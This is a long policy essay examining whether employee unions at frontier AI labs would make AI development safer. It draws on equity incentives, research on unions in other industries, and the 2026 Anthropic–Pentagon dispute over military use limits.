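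Equity does not decide the matter for every employee. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, left the company in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He believed this would cost him vested equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the equity back. He was clearly more cautious than his managers, but the choices of people who leave in protest are weak evidence of how the majority who stay would vote.

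In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. It is the broadest public expression of concern from inside the labs, but it doesn't show whether staff and managers have different views, because the signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so signing carried no risk at either company. The statement also doesn't call for anyone to slow down now. A shareholder could comfortably sign it, because if every lab had to slow down, none would lose customers to rivals by doing so.

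Anthropic's prospectus takes a similar position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets it to mean that the company will not slow its development alone.

No public survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the views of lab staff with those of their managers. The nearest substitute, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, many of them academics with no lab equity. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, about 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and about 38% chose a faster one. If people without shares were that divided, a lab could have a majority for speed even if none of its staff owned stock. The union could easily run an anonymous survey that asked about specific delays and broke down the answers by size of equity grant, and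 the results would be more useful than anything now available.

### What happens at firms where workers hold votes

Research on other industries at first seems to weaken the objection. In *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (2006), the finance scholars Olubunmi Faleye, Vikas Mehrotra and Randall Morck compared listed American companies in which employees held at least 5% of the voting shares with other listed companies. The first group took fewer risks, invested less in long-term assets and grew more slowly. They also created fewer jobs, were less productive and did less to maximise the value of their shares.

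Faleye and colleagues propose that giving workers shares does not make them think like investors, because they also have a stake in their jobs. Shares gain from successful risks, but a job pays the same wage after a success and may vanish after a failure. On this account, most workers' jobs are worth far more to them than their shares, so they use their votes to protect their jobs, even if that lowers the share price.

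At a frontier lab, employees' shares are worth more than their annual salaries. If a factory worker earns $60,000 a year and owns $20,000 of company stock, a 15% fall in the stock loses them $3,000, or less than three weeks' wages, so a safer job is easily worth it. An engineer with a $500,000 salary and $4 million in equity loses more than a year's pay if the stock falls by the same percentage. The engineer therefore has more reason to protect the share price, and a larger grant makes that reason stronger.

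Faleye and colleagues also measured business risk, such as unstable returns, not the risk of a dangerous model. Workers who wanted secure revenue might postpone an expensive training run, which would slow the lab down. They might just as easily rush out a half-tested product to beat a competitor, because missing the market is a business risk too. The comparison also doesn't prove that employee votes caused the caution. Some companies gave workers large blocks of stock to fend off a takeover or save cash in hard times, and those companies might have grown slowly anyway.

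The study undermines the strong version of the objection, that owning shares is enough to make workers vote like other shareholders. But its result depends on workers' jobs being worth more than their shares, which is clearly not the case at Anthropic.

### Would bargaining make a lab more careful anyway?

*Unions for AI safety?* replies that critics should compare a lab where managers have to bargain with staff to one where managers decide alone, rather than comparing staff with managers. The lab that bargains can be more cautious even if its staff are no more cautious than its managers.

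Bargaining can make a lab more careful if the agreement makes the safety commitment the default and requires both sides to consent before anyone weakens it. Suppose managers would want to drop a commitment in five out of ten difficult situations, and staff would agree to drop it in six. If the two groups judge independently, both will want to drop it in only three. The lab becomes more careful than either group would be alone, even though the staff in this example are less cautious than the managers.

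Shared equity weakens the effect of requiring staff consent, because managers and staff who both own shares do not judge independently. When a rival's new release threatens the share price, it frightens both groups at once. If staff consent every time managers ask, the lab still drops the commitment in five situations out of ten, as it would if managers decided alone. Requiring staff consent protects the commitment most when staff and managers have different interests, which is an argument for including staff with little equity in the bargaining unit.

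A union can also do harm outside the lab. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a union slightly more cautious than management might still be less cautious than lawmakers, and could lobby them to go easier on the industry. At Anthropic, staff shares already affect a safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. The safeguard would weaken if employees became wealthier and less worried.

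A union could instead try to change the incentives through the pay agreement. Equity discourages caution because staff who strike or resign may lose unvested shares, and because slowing down may lower the share price. A contract could address the first problem by letting vesting continue during a strike, or by bringing it forward for anyone who leaves after the lab breaks a written safety commitment. That would make a threat to stop work more believable, but it would not protect staff from a lower share price.

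The contract could compensate staff with extra shares after any delay that the safety commitment requires. If the price fell by 15%, the engineer's $4 million would shrink to $3.4 million, and about 18% more shares would restore it. For 1,000 such employees, the company would have to give out about $600 million in stock, at the expense of its other shareholders. Working out how much of the fall the delay had caused would be difficult, so the contract would probably need a fixed formula, such as a set number of extra shares for each month of delay. Paying more of the salary in cash would be simpler, though few Anthropic employees would have chosen that in the past three years.

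These clauses have a legal advantage over most safety demands because they concern pay. In *Richfield Oil* (1954), the US labor board ruled that the duty to bargain over wages covered an employee stock purchase plan. British law can also compel talks on pay, although a tribunal might have to decide whether "pay" includes share awards. A union could therefore make a lab discuss who bears the cost of a delay, even if the lab refuses to discuss the delay itself.

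## Would a union put its members' jobs ahead of public safety?

A lab union would probably put its members' jobs ahead of protecting the public from the lab's models if it had to choose. It would not always have to choose, because some dangers threaten members and the public alike, and some safety measures create work. In other industries, unions have done better at reducing dangers to their own members than at preventing harm to customers and neighbours.

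A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* compared lab staff with fossil fuel workers, police officers and dockworkers, whose unions often want things that are bad for everyone else. The commenter expected a union at an AI lab to want its employer to "aggressively commercialize".

### Why unions follow their typical member

Union leaders need their members' votes. British law requires a union to elect its general secretary and executive at least every five years, and American local unions have to elect their officers at least every three. Members usually vote on the contract too. A leader who negotiates a strong safety clause but no pay rise could lose both the contract vote and the next election.

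Suppose a union has 1,001 members, lined up by how much pay they would give up for a safety clause. The 501st member, whom political scientists call the median voter, decides a majority vote because 500 others would give up at least as much pay. A member who would give up half their salary has one vote, like everyone else.

American law also requires a recognised union to represent everyone in the bargaining unit fairly, including people who never joined. Courts let unions set their own priorities within that duty, so a union may pursue a safety clause. But the union owes the duty only to people in the unit, so a stranger harmed by the company's product cannot claim that the union breached it by ignoring them. Heitz, Wang and Wang (2024) point out in *The power of the people* that economic models of bargaining also overlook outsiders, usually having a union that maximises its members' welfare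 and a manager who maximises shareholder value.

In November 2026, about 3,000 workers at the Canadian telecoms company TELUS approved a new contract, with 83% in favour. The president of their union branch said, "Our members told us they wanted stability and security in their jobs" (St. Pierre, 2026, *3,000 United Steelworkers members reach new contract with TELUS*), and the negotiators set out to get that. A union is supposed to pursue what its members want, but nobody asks people outside the union what they want.

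Unions do sometimes campaign in the public interest. The United Auto Workers, which represents American car workers, claims some of the credit for the Clean Air Act of 1970. Such a law puts members' jobs at less risk than a clause in their own contract would, because it also binds their employer's competitors.

### Trading a safety clause for job security

Suppose a union at an AI lab asks for protection against layoffs and a clause that bars the lab from releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. The lab offers the layoff protection if the union drops the safety clause.

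Without protection, each member has a 10% chance of losing their job during the contract. With it, the chance is 2%. If losing the job would cost $300,000 in pay and unvested equity, the protection is worth $24,000 to each member. They disagree much more about the safety clause:

| Group | Members | Value of layoff protection to each | Value of safety clause to each | Vote on the lab's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
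| Very worried about AI | 250 | $24,000 | $100,000 | Against |
| Slightly worried | 750 | $24,000 | $5,000 | For |

The union accepts the offer by 750 votes to 250, even though its members together value the safety clause more ($28.75 million) than the layoff protection ($24 million). The vote does not measure how strongly the minority feels, and the public has no vote.

The lab has good reason to make the offer. If layoff protection costs it $15 million and waiting for the tests would cost $40 million, the trade saves it $25 million. This can happen without anyone being corrupt or even careless, since the union's leaders are delivering what three-quarters of their members wanted.

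The safety clause is the obvious thing to give up, because an American lab can refuse to discuss it. The union could protect the clause by requiring, in its own rules, a large majority vote to give it up. In this example, an 80% requirement would have been enough, but two-thirds would not. Members would be more likely to adopt such a rule before anyone was worried about layoffs.

### When the danger is to members

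Unions have a strong reason to act when the people at risk are their own members. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared accidents at 2,635 American underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010, of which 355 were unionised for at least part of that time. She allowed for differences in the mines' size, age, productivity and past safety record, among other things. Her main estimates were:

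| Outcome | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% fewer |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations | 24% fewer |
| All reported injuries | 15% more |
| Other injuries, such as repetitive strain | 35% more |

The estimate for deaths is imprecise because only 353 miners died in the whole period. The true reduction could plausibly be from 29% to 83%, compared with 14% to 32% for traumatic injuries.

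Morantz thinks the difference in strains more likely comes from how union and non-union mines report injuries. It would be odd if unions prevented amputations but caused strains. A company can hardly hide a death, but a non-union miner who fears the boss may not report a bad back. Some union miners may also exaggerate minor injuries.

Miners chose whether to unionise, so union and non-union mines may have differed in other ways. For example, Morantz could not see whether union miners were more experienced. But most researchers believe that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make unions look less effective than they are. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s mostly found no benefit, so a union does not seem to make a mine safer automatically.

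Under the miners' union's contract with the main group of coal companies, a committee at each mine had the unusual power to inspect the site, accompany government inspectors and, in extreme cases, shut down a dangerous section. This is a precedent for letting staff halt work on safety grounds, and the companies that agreed to it stayed in business. But miners who close a tunnel are protecting themselves and their friends. They can also usually agree on what a bad roof looks like, while lab staff may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The coal evidence would apply most directly to a lab where an accident could infect the staff.

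### When the danger is to customers and neighbours

Most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm have never worked at a lab, so a closer comparison is research on whether unions make products safer for buyers.

In *Labor Unions and Product Quality Failures*, Kini, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that unionised companies had to recall defective products more often. They used 6,735 recalls over 11 years in 42 industries, according to The Hill's *Competition key to determining effects of increased unionization* (2022). The recalls covered goods such as food, medicines, cars and household products.

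Unionised companies may differ from others in many ways, so Kini and colleagues also looked at close union elections. A company where the union got 51% of the vote probably resembles one where it got 49%, so the union is a likely cause of any difference in recalls afterwards. Companies where the union narrowly won had more recalls, and the difference was larger in states where unions are stronger.

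Their main explanation is that unions raised costs, which left companies with less to invest in quality. They also found weaker evidence that unions lowered morale and resisted new technology. In *Labor Unions Reduce Product Quality* (2022), the economics blog Marginal Revolution favored a different explanation, that unions make it harder to discipline careless workers.

A recall also requires somebody to find the defect. Some of the extra recalls could reflect honesty if union members report faults more readily, as union miners may do with injuries. That is speculation, but it would matter a great deal for AI, where the worst outcome is a defect that nobody reports.

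These explanations don't all apply equally well to a frontier lab. A lab usually spends more on computing than on staff, so a pay rise is less likely to reduce spending on safety tests. Resistance to new technology is a more realistic worry. If automated tests became better than human ones at finding dangerous abilities, a union might defend the human testers' jobs and so make the lab's models less safe.

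Heitz and colleagues compared how unions affect insiders and outsiders. They scored large listed companies on 148 environmental and social measures from 2002 to 2021, and separated measures that mainly help employees, such as training and workplace safety, from those that mainly help others, such as emissions and human rights. After unions narrowly won elections, the scores for employees improved and the scores for outsiders got worse. Cautious estimates put the effect on yearly score changes at plus 16.7% for the diversity score and minus 5.7% for the emissions score. Companies' actual records also showed fewer worker injuries and higher emissions of some toxic gases.

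The effect on some of these measures was stronger at companies short of money, which suggests that unions often harm outsiders indirectly, by winning resources that would otherwise have gone to them. Sometimes the conflict is direct. In 2018, thousands of Marriott housekeepers went on strike, partly to end a scheme that rewarded guests for skipping daily cleaning. The scheme saved water and energy but cut the housekeepers' hours. They won better training, healthcare and parental leave, but the scheme continued until Marriott dropped it because of the pandemic.

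This is better evidence for the objection than the recall study, because it covers employees and outsiders at the same companies. But it measures ordinary company policies, and none of its scores resembles a decision about whether to release a dangerous model. The housekeepers' case is easier to apply to AI labs. A lab that delays a model may need fewer sales and support staff, and those workers would have the same reason to object as the housekeepers.

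### What a bitter dispute did to tyres

Labour disputes can endanger the public even when neither side intends it. In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (working paper 2002, final version 2004), Krueger and Mas studied a dispute at the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone. In 1994 the company demanded 12-hour rotating shifts and 30% lower pay for new staff. Workers at its plant in Decatur, Illinois, went on strike that July, and the company hired replacements. The union offered to return in May 1995, but the company took strikers back only gradually, and the two sides did not agree on a contract until December 1996.

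In August 2000, Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres whose treads could suddenly come off. American regulators linked the Firestone tyres they were investigating to 271 deaths. Krueger and Mas compared tyres by where and when they were made. Tyres made in Decatur during the dispute were at least 15 times as likely as those from other plants to lead to a claim for damage or injury within four years. After allowing for the tyres' age, model and other differences, they still found more than four times as many claims as they would have expected without the dispute. They estimated that the extra defects killed more than 40 people.

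The timing of the complaints does not fit the obvious explanation that inexperienced replacements made the faulty tyres. Complaints were relatively low for tyres that the replacements made early in the strike. They were high for tyres made in early 1994, when the company was demanding concessions and the regular staff were still at work, and they peaked for tyres made when returning strikers and replacements worked side by side. Krueger and Mas suspect that resentment, or the accumulated strain of the dispute, caused many of the defects.

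The strike alone does not explain the increase in claims either. Workers at the company's unionised plant in Quebec went on strike over benefits for six months in the same period. Quebec law forbids hiring replacements, so the company did not, and the plant's tyres showed no clear increase in claims. The study is therefore more evidence against badly handled disputes than against unions. Krueger and Mas also warn against applying one company's experience to other industries.

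The most worrying part for a lab is that many of the bad tyres in Decatur were made while union members were at work and angry, so exempting safety testers from a strike might not be enough. Lab staff who returned after losing a strike might check a model less carefully or stop warning managers about problems. If the lab had replaced them with AI agents during the strike, returning staff might also have to work beside those agents and correct their mistakes. Krueger and Mas suggest that governments could require extra inspections of products made during a dispute. Outside reviewers could similarly inspect models trained or tested during one.

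### What unions have won on AI so far

No frontier lab has a union contract, so the nearest examples come mostly from companies that use AI, where unions have won many contract terms on technology. The NewsGuild, which represents American journalists, had between 85 and 90 contracts with AI terms by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. Lisa Kresge, a researcher at Berkeley, reviewed over 500 contracts for *Negotiating Tech* (2025) and found terms on technology in more than 175.

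Most of the AI terms that unions describe protect members' jobs and pay, or limit how managers use AI on them. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (April 2026) reported that unions were prioritizing language against AI-related mass layoffs and excessive surveillance. A contract for seven workers at Solid State Books, a bookshop in Washington, lets AI improve their work but not replace it, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. The national union's staff supplied the wording, so other shops may well get the same clause. The contract at the games company ZeniMax similarly requires AI to support workers instead of replacing them. Hollywood actors have won a right to refuse digital copies of themselves.

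In a survey of 1,634 American union members in early 2025, 38% said their contract had at least one term on automated management or monitoring, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). More than 40% did not know what their contract contained on the subject. If union members at an AI lab knew as little about their contract, many might not notice their union trading away a safety clause.

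Technology workers have also organised around jobs. In May 2026, 2,100 IT employees at the University of California voted to join a union, the largest such campaign in American history. *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (Jacobin, 2026) reports members saying that the layoff protections in the union's existing contract helped persuade them. Alongside job security, the campaign raised the question of how the university governs AI.

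A few union contract terms on AI do more for people outside the union. At the news site Politico, managers introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission. The union took the managers to arbitration, and they dismantled the tools. This benefited readers, but also the journalists whose work the tools might have replaced. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, the hospital group Kaiser Permanente has agreed to consider its staff's views when it makes decisions about AI. That could help patients if nurses notice errors that managers miss.

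In both cases, the staff's professional standards and their own interests point in the same direction. The economist Michael Farren, in his article in The Hill, criticised unions in general but thought they might protect customers where workers have a stake in those customers' welfare. He mentioned 15,000 nurses in Minnesota who struck in 2022, partly because each had to look after too many patients. Hiring more nurses makes patients safer and gives the union more members.

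A lab union could ask for a minimum number of safety testers on each model. Some members' jobs would then depend on the clause, so the union would be less likely to trade it away. A clause that might stop a release would lack that protection because no group of members would depend on it for their jobs. The safety terms that survive bargaining may therefore be those that require more work before a release, even when the safest decision is not to release the model.

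### Do secure jobs make it easier to report dangers?

One reply to the objection is that job security itself helps the public. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people who cannot easily lose their jobs are more willing to raise safety concerns or become whistleblowers, even if their union has no interest in AI safety. Union mines report more minor injuries than non-union mines, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it.

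Layoff protection stops a company from cutting jobs to save money, but it may not help an engineer whom managers accuse of disloyalty. That engineer needs a "just cause" clause, the usual union protection against dismissal without a good reason. The News Guild of Maine won one, along with AI protections, in a November 2026 contract covering nearly 200 newspaper workers, according to Phillips in *News Guild of Maine Ratifies Historic, Expanded Contract*.

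The same clause would protect an engineer who reports a skipped test and make it harder to dismiss the one who skipped it. Protecting the engineer who reports is probably more important at a lab, because managers can usually move a careless engineer to other work but may never learn of a danger that an engineer is afraid to report. The union in the earlier example would therefore have done more for the public by trading its safety clause for just cause instead of layoff protection.

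### Would fear of a catastrophe change the vote?

An AI disaster that killed everyone would kill union members too, so they have a selfish reason to prevent one. The best evidence that this kind of self-interest matters comes from factories. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) compared plants after close union elections and found that those where the union won released more toxic waste overall but had fewer catastrophic releases. Catastrophic releases endanger the workers themselves, while much of the harm from slow pollution falls on people downstream.

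A lab union might behave similarly. It could take seriously the risk of losing control of a model but pay less attention to fraud, surveillance or military use abroad, which mostly harm other people. The DeepMind campaign, which began over harm to people in Gaza, shows that staff can care about harm to others. But those organisers volunteered, and a whole bargaining unit may have different priorities.

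Even a selfish member might refuse to trade the safety clause for layoff protection. The protection is worth $24,000. If a life is valued at $13 million, the figure regulators use, the clause is worth more than that to a member whose risk of dying it cuts by more than about 0.18 percentage points, or one chance in 540.

That is a lot to expect from one clause at one lab, when other companies could build a similar model. Members also know what a layoff is like and may have watched colleagues go through one, but nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. They may therefore give the risk of layoffs more weight than the arithmetic supports.

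### Would a union founded over ethics be different?

People who join a union because of Gaza or AI risk probably care more about outsiders than the average coal miner or tyre worker needs to. If the 250 very worried members in the earlier example formed their own union, they would unanimously reject the lab's offer, but they would not be a majority of the 1,000 staff. To win a recognition ballot, they would need support from colleagues who want better pay or safer jobs, and those colleagues would also vote on the contract. A members-only union can more easily keep its original purpose, but the company does not have to bargain with it.

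Kickstarter, an American crowdfunding company, is an example of how quickly layoffs can change what such a union does. In 2018 its staff protested when managers decided to remove a comic book project called *Always Punch Nazis*. The dispute helped start a union drive, and the union won its election in February 2020 by 46 votes to 37. Within three months the pandemic had reduced the company's income, and about two-fifths of the staff left through layoffs and buyouts. The union's first big negotiation was over severance pay, and it won four months' pay. When its members went on strike in 2025, the main issues were pay and a four-day week.

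The union did not necessarily betray its founders, since members about to lose their jobs need help at once and a dispute over a comic book can wait. But a lab cannot always postpone a decision about a dangerous model until the layoffs are over.

The Alphabet Workers Union has moved in a similar direction. Its founders wanted a say in which projects the company took on, and many had protested against military contracts. Alphabet cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and the union's petition of July 2026 was about layoffs. However, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) describes tech workers who still organise against their companies' work for the American military and immigration police. Layoffs seem to add a demand that most members share, and the union then has to divide its limited bargaining power between that demand and the older ones.

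Whether DeepMind's unions would put jobs ahead of safety is untested, and their published demands don't mention layoffs. If DeepMind began to replace researchers with AI, Google could offer the unions job guarantees in exchange for silence about its work with the Pentagon, and the members who joined because of Gaza might be outvoted.

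## Who should decide on military use?

Elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that, and Anthropic doesn't either. People disagree about whether a supplier may attach conditions to what it sells, and whether the supplier's staff may do so. The objection that these decisions belong to elected governments is strong against a staff veto, but much weaker against a right for staff to be consulted or to refuse work.

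### The case against a say for staff

Voters choose the government that directs the armed forces, and they can remove it if they dislike the result. A veto over military sales would give AI researchers a second way to influence defence policy, one that nurses and soldiers don't have, and voters couldn't remove the researchers if they used it badly.

DeepMind illustrates the objection. There, 301 yes votes could be enough to let the unions negotiate for the whole London office, and one of their demands is that the US military stop using Google's AI. About 77 million Americans voted for the president who appointed Pete Hegseth to run that military. Many of the London staff cannot vote in American elections, and they will never see some of the intelligence that ministers and generals see.

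The objection holds even for people who dislike the present US government, because a rule about who decides has to be acceptable even when the staff are wrong. Suppose a lab's staff had voted in 2022 to cut off every army helping Ukraine because they believed Western weapons were prolonging the war. Many people who support the DeepMind campaign would have called that an abuse of power.

Supporters of military work add that democracies need capable defence. When Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, it cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to work together on national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Authoritarian states do not need their engineers' consent, so if the best engineers in democracies refuse to help their own armies, power could shift towards unelected governments.

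### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the objection against executives. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

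In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. It kept the restriction on autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons without human control. It kept the one on surveillance because, it argued, AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be able to buy location records from data brokers legally, and an AI model could use them to study everyone's movements, which no team of analysts could do.

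The first reason is a manufacturer's judgement about its own product, of the kind aircraft engine suppliers make all the time. The second is a judgement about what the law should be, and the democratic objection applies much more strongly to it.

Anthropic could not enforce either limit by technical means, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not alter or switch off a model after delivery. Dario Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

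Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

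### The government's argument

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, set out the official reasons in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to restrict the military more than the law did, that it could change the model's behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that it had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained the last claim by saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits.

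Michael's account, if accurate, is the strongest fact on the government's side. Few voters would want a commander to have to call a company for permission during combat. But Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its written terms.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

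The government also argued that acceptable limits could be followed by new ones. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that a department that did not trust the company could simply stop buying from it.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, put the objection more carefully than Hegseth did. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it rejects a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". This is a fair concern, because an army that has built its software around one model cannot replace that model quickly. But Anthropic's two limits were in the company's terms throughout, including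 when the Pentagon cleared it for top-secret work.

### Two rulings that point in different directions

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so the company challenged him in two courts. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington:

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
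| Does an open limit on use count as a risk? | No | It can, whatever the motive |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |

Lin noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Hegseth signed the label. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close". Lin concluded that the government did not really fear sabotage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also struck down the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

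The Washington judges applied a broader law from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had no hidden switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and the military will want new versions. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that they did not matter.

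Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning matters to unions because, if the majority's reading stands, a lab that adopts limits at its staff's insistence faces the same risk as one whose chief executive wanted them. Anthropic says the Pentagon's label has cost it billions of dollars in business. Managers could therefore truthfully tell a union that its demand might cost the lab far more than one contract.

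### The position in late 2026

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Washington label remains in force in the meantime.

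The Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a BBC report. It had planned to remove the model by the end of August but needed longer because so many systems contained it. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir runs one of the military systems that used Claude, so he had an interest in saying so.

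If Sankar is right, Anthropic's refusal neither weakened American defence nor overrode the voters, since their government still got what it wanted from another supplier. Both parts of the objection depend on whether the government can replace the lab. A refusal harms defence and takes power from the government when only one lab can do the job, but it does little of either when other suppliers are just as good.

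Some of Anthropic's technology may have been hard to replace. According to press reports in the California record, the National Security Agency began using the company's Mythos model in the spring, weeks after Trump had told every agency to stop using its products. The objection is therefore stronger for some models than for others, and its strength can change within months.

### What changes when staff set the limit

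Anthropic's executives set its two limits and wrote them into the terms before the sale, and the Pentagon knew whom to negotiate with. A staff veto would be less predictable, because a union elects new leaders, sets new demands when its contract expires, and may call a strike during an operation. The government's worry about "new red lines" would be more reasonable with a staff veto than it was with Anthropic.

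Staff also know less, since most engineers would have to judge a classified operation from news reports. They are better placed to judge general categories of use, because they run the tests of, for example, whether a model can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer.

On the other hand, executives may give in to the government on military use because they want other favours from it, such as permits for data centres or lighter regulation. Most staff, including engineers who refuse to work on a weapons project, are not negotiating for such favours.

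A foreign worker has a stronger case than a citizen for refusing military work, but a weaker case for vetoing it. Biddle describes Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned over Google's American and Israeli contracts, as an Italian living in London. She cannot vote for the American or Israeli government, so neither can claim her obedience as a citizen. But if she could stop an American company from selling to the American government, American voters could reasonably ask what gave her that power.

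A secret research strike, in which staff hold back work without saying so, would be the hardest kind of pressure to defend. Anthropic stated its limits openly, and two of the three appeals judges still found a security risk. A secret strike would give the Pentagon a much better reason to distrust a lab, and it would give the public no chance to argue with the staff.

Lab staff can also influence military policy without bargaining. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Such briefs raise no democratic problem, because anyone may try to persuade a judge and the judge still makes the decision.

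### Wellington and Winter's argument

*The Limits of Collective Bargaining in Public Employment*, published in 1969 by the Yale law professors Harry Wellington and Ralph Winter, is the classic statement of the worry about unions and public policy. It is about city workers such as teachers and refuse collectors. New York's teachers had gone on strike in 1968 over who should control local schools.

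Their argument starts with private companies. If a union at a car factory wins very high wages, the company has to raise its prices, customers buy other cars, and union members lose their jobs. The market therefore limits what the union can sensibly demand. A city is different because its residents usually can't buy policing or garbage collection elsewhere. When city workers strike, residents suffer at once and press the mayor to settle.

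Parents, taxpayers and tenants also want things from the mayor, and they can vote, lobby and protest. The union can do all of that, but it can also stop an essential service and negotiate with the city in private. Wellington and Winter concluded that full bargaining rights would give one group too much influence over decisions that belong to everyone. They accepted some bargaining by public employees but wanted to keep strikes illegal and limit the subjects open to bargaining.

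John Burton and Charles Krider argued in 1970 that the two professors had exaggerated the difference, since cities also face limits on spending and not every public service is essential. Clyde Summers, a labour lawyer, pointed out that voters who want low taxes heavily outnumber public employees, so bargaining may only restore the balance. His reply works well for pay but less well for policy, where workers face no such built-in majority.

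The market limits a union at a lab that sells software to the Pentagon, but in a different way from the one Wellington and Winter described. They assumed that workers want to keep the customer. The DeepMind organisers want Google to lose two of its customers, so the loss of those contracts would not restrain them. The market would restrain them only if Google also lost other business, as Anthropic did.

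The rest of the argument depends on whether the government can buy elsewhere. A city has only one police force, but Hegseth boasted of having many AI suppliers. A strike at DeepMind would put pressure on Google, but the Pentagon could turn to a competitor. The strike would not leave rubbish in the streets or frighten voters into calling their representatives. A union at one of several private suppliers therefore has far less power over policy than a teachers' union.

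That would change if one lab had a model that no rival could match, or if staff at all the leading labs acted together, as some supporters of safety unions want. But the more completely staff cut off alternative suppliers, the more they would resemble Wellington and Winter's police force, which would make the democratic objection much stronger.

Of the three kinds of staff say, the veto comes closest to what worried them. Consultation inside a company is milder than a union bargaining with a city, because the government is still the other party to the contract and can reject whatever the company and its staff propose. A right to refuse military work gives staff no part in the decision.

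### How good are the replies?

Supporters of a staff say have four main replies to the democratic objection. Each works for some demands and not others:

| Reply | Refusal right | Consultation | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives are not elected either | Not needed | Strong | Weak |
| Declining to work is not governing | Strong | Not needed | Fails |
| Legislatures can still act | Strong | Strong | Partly works |
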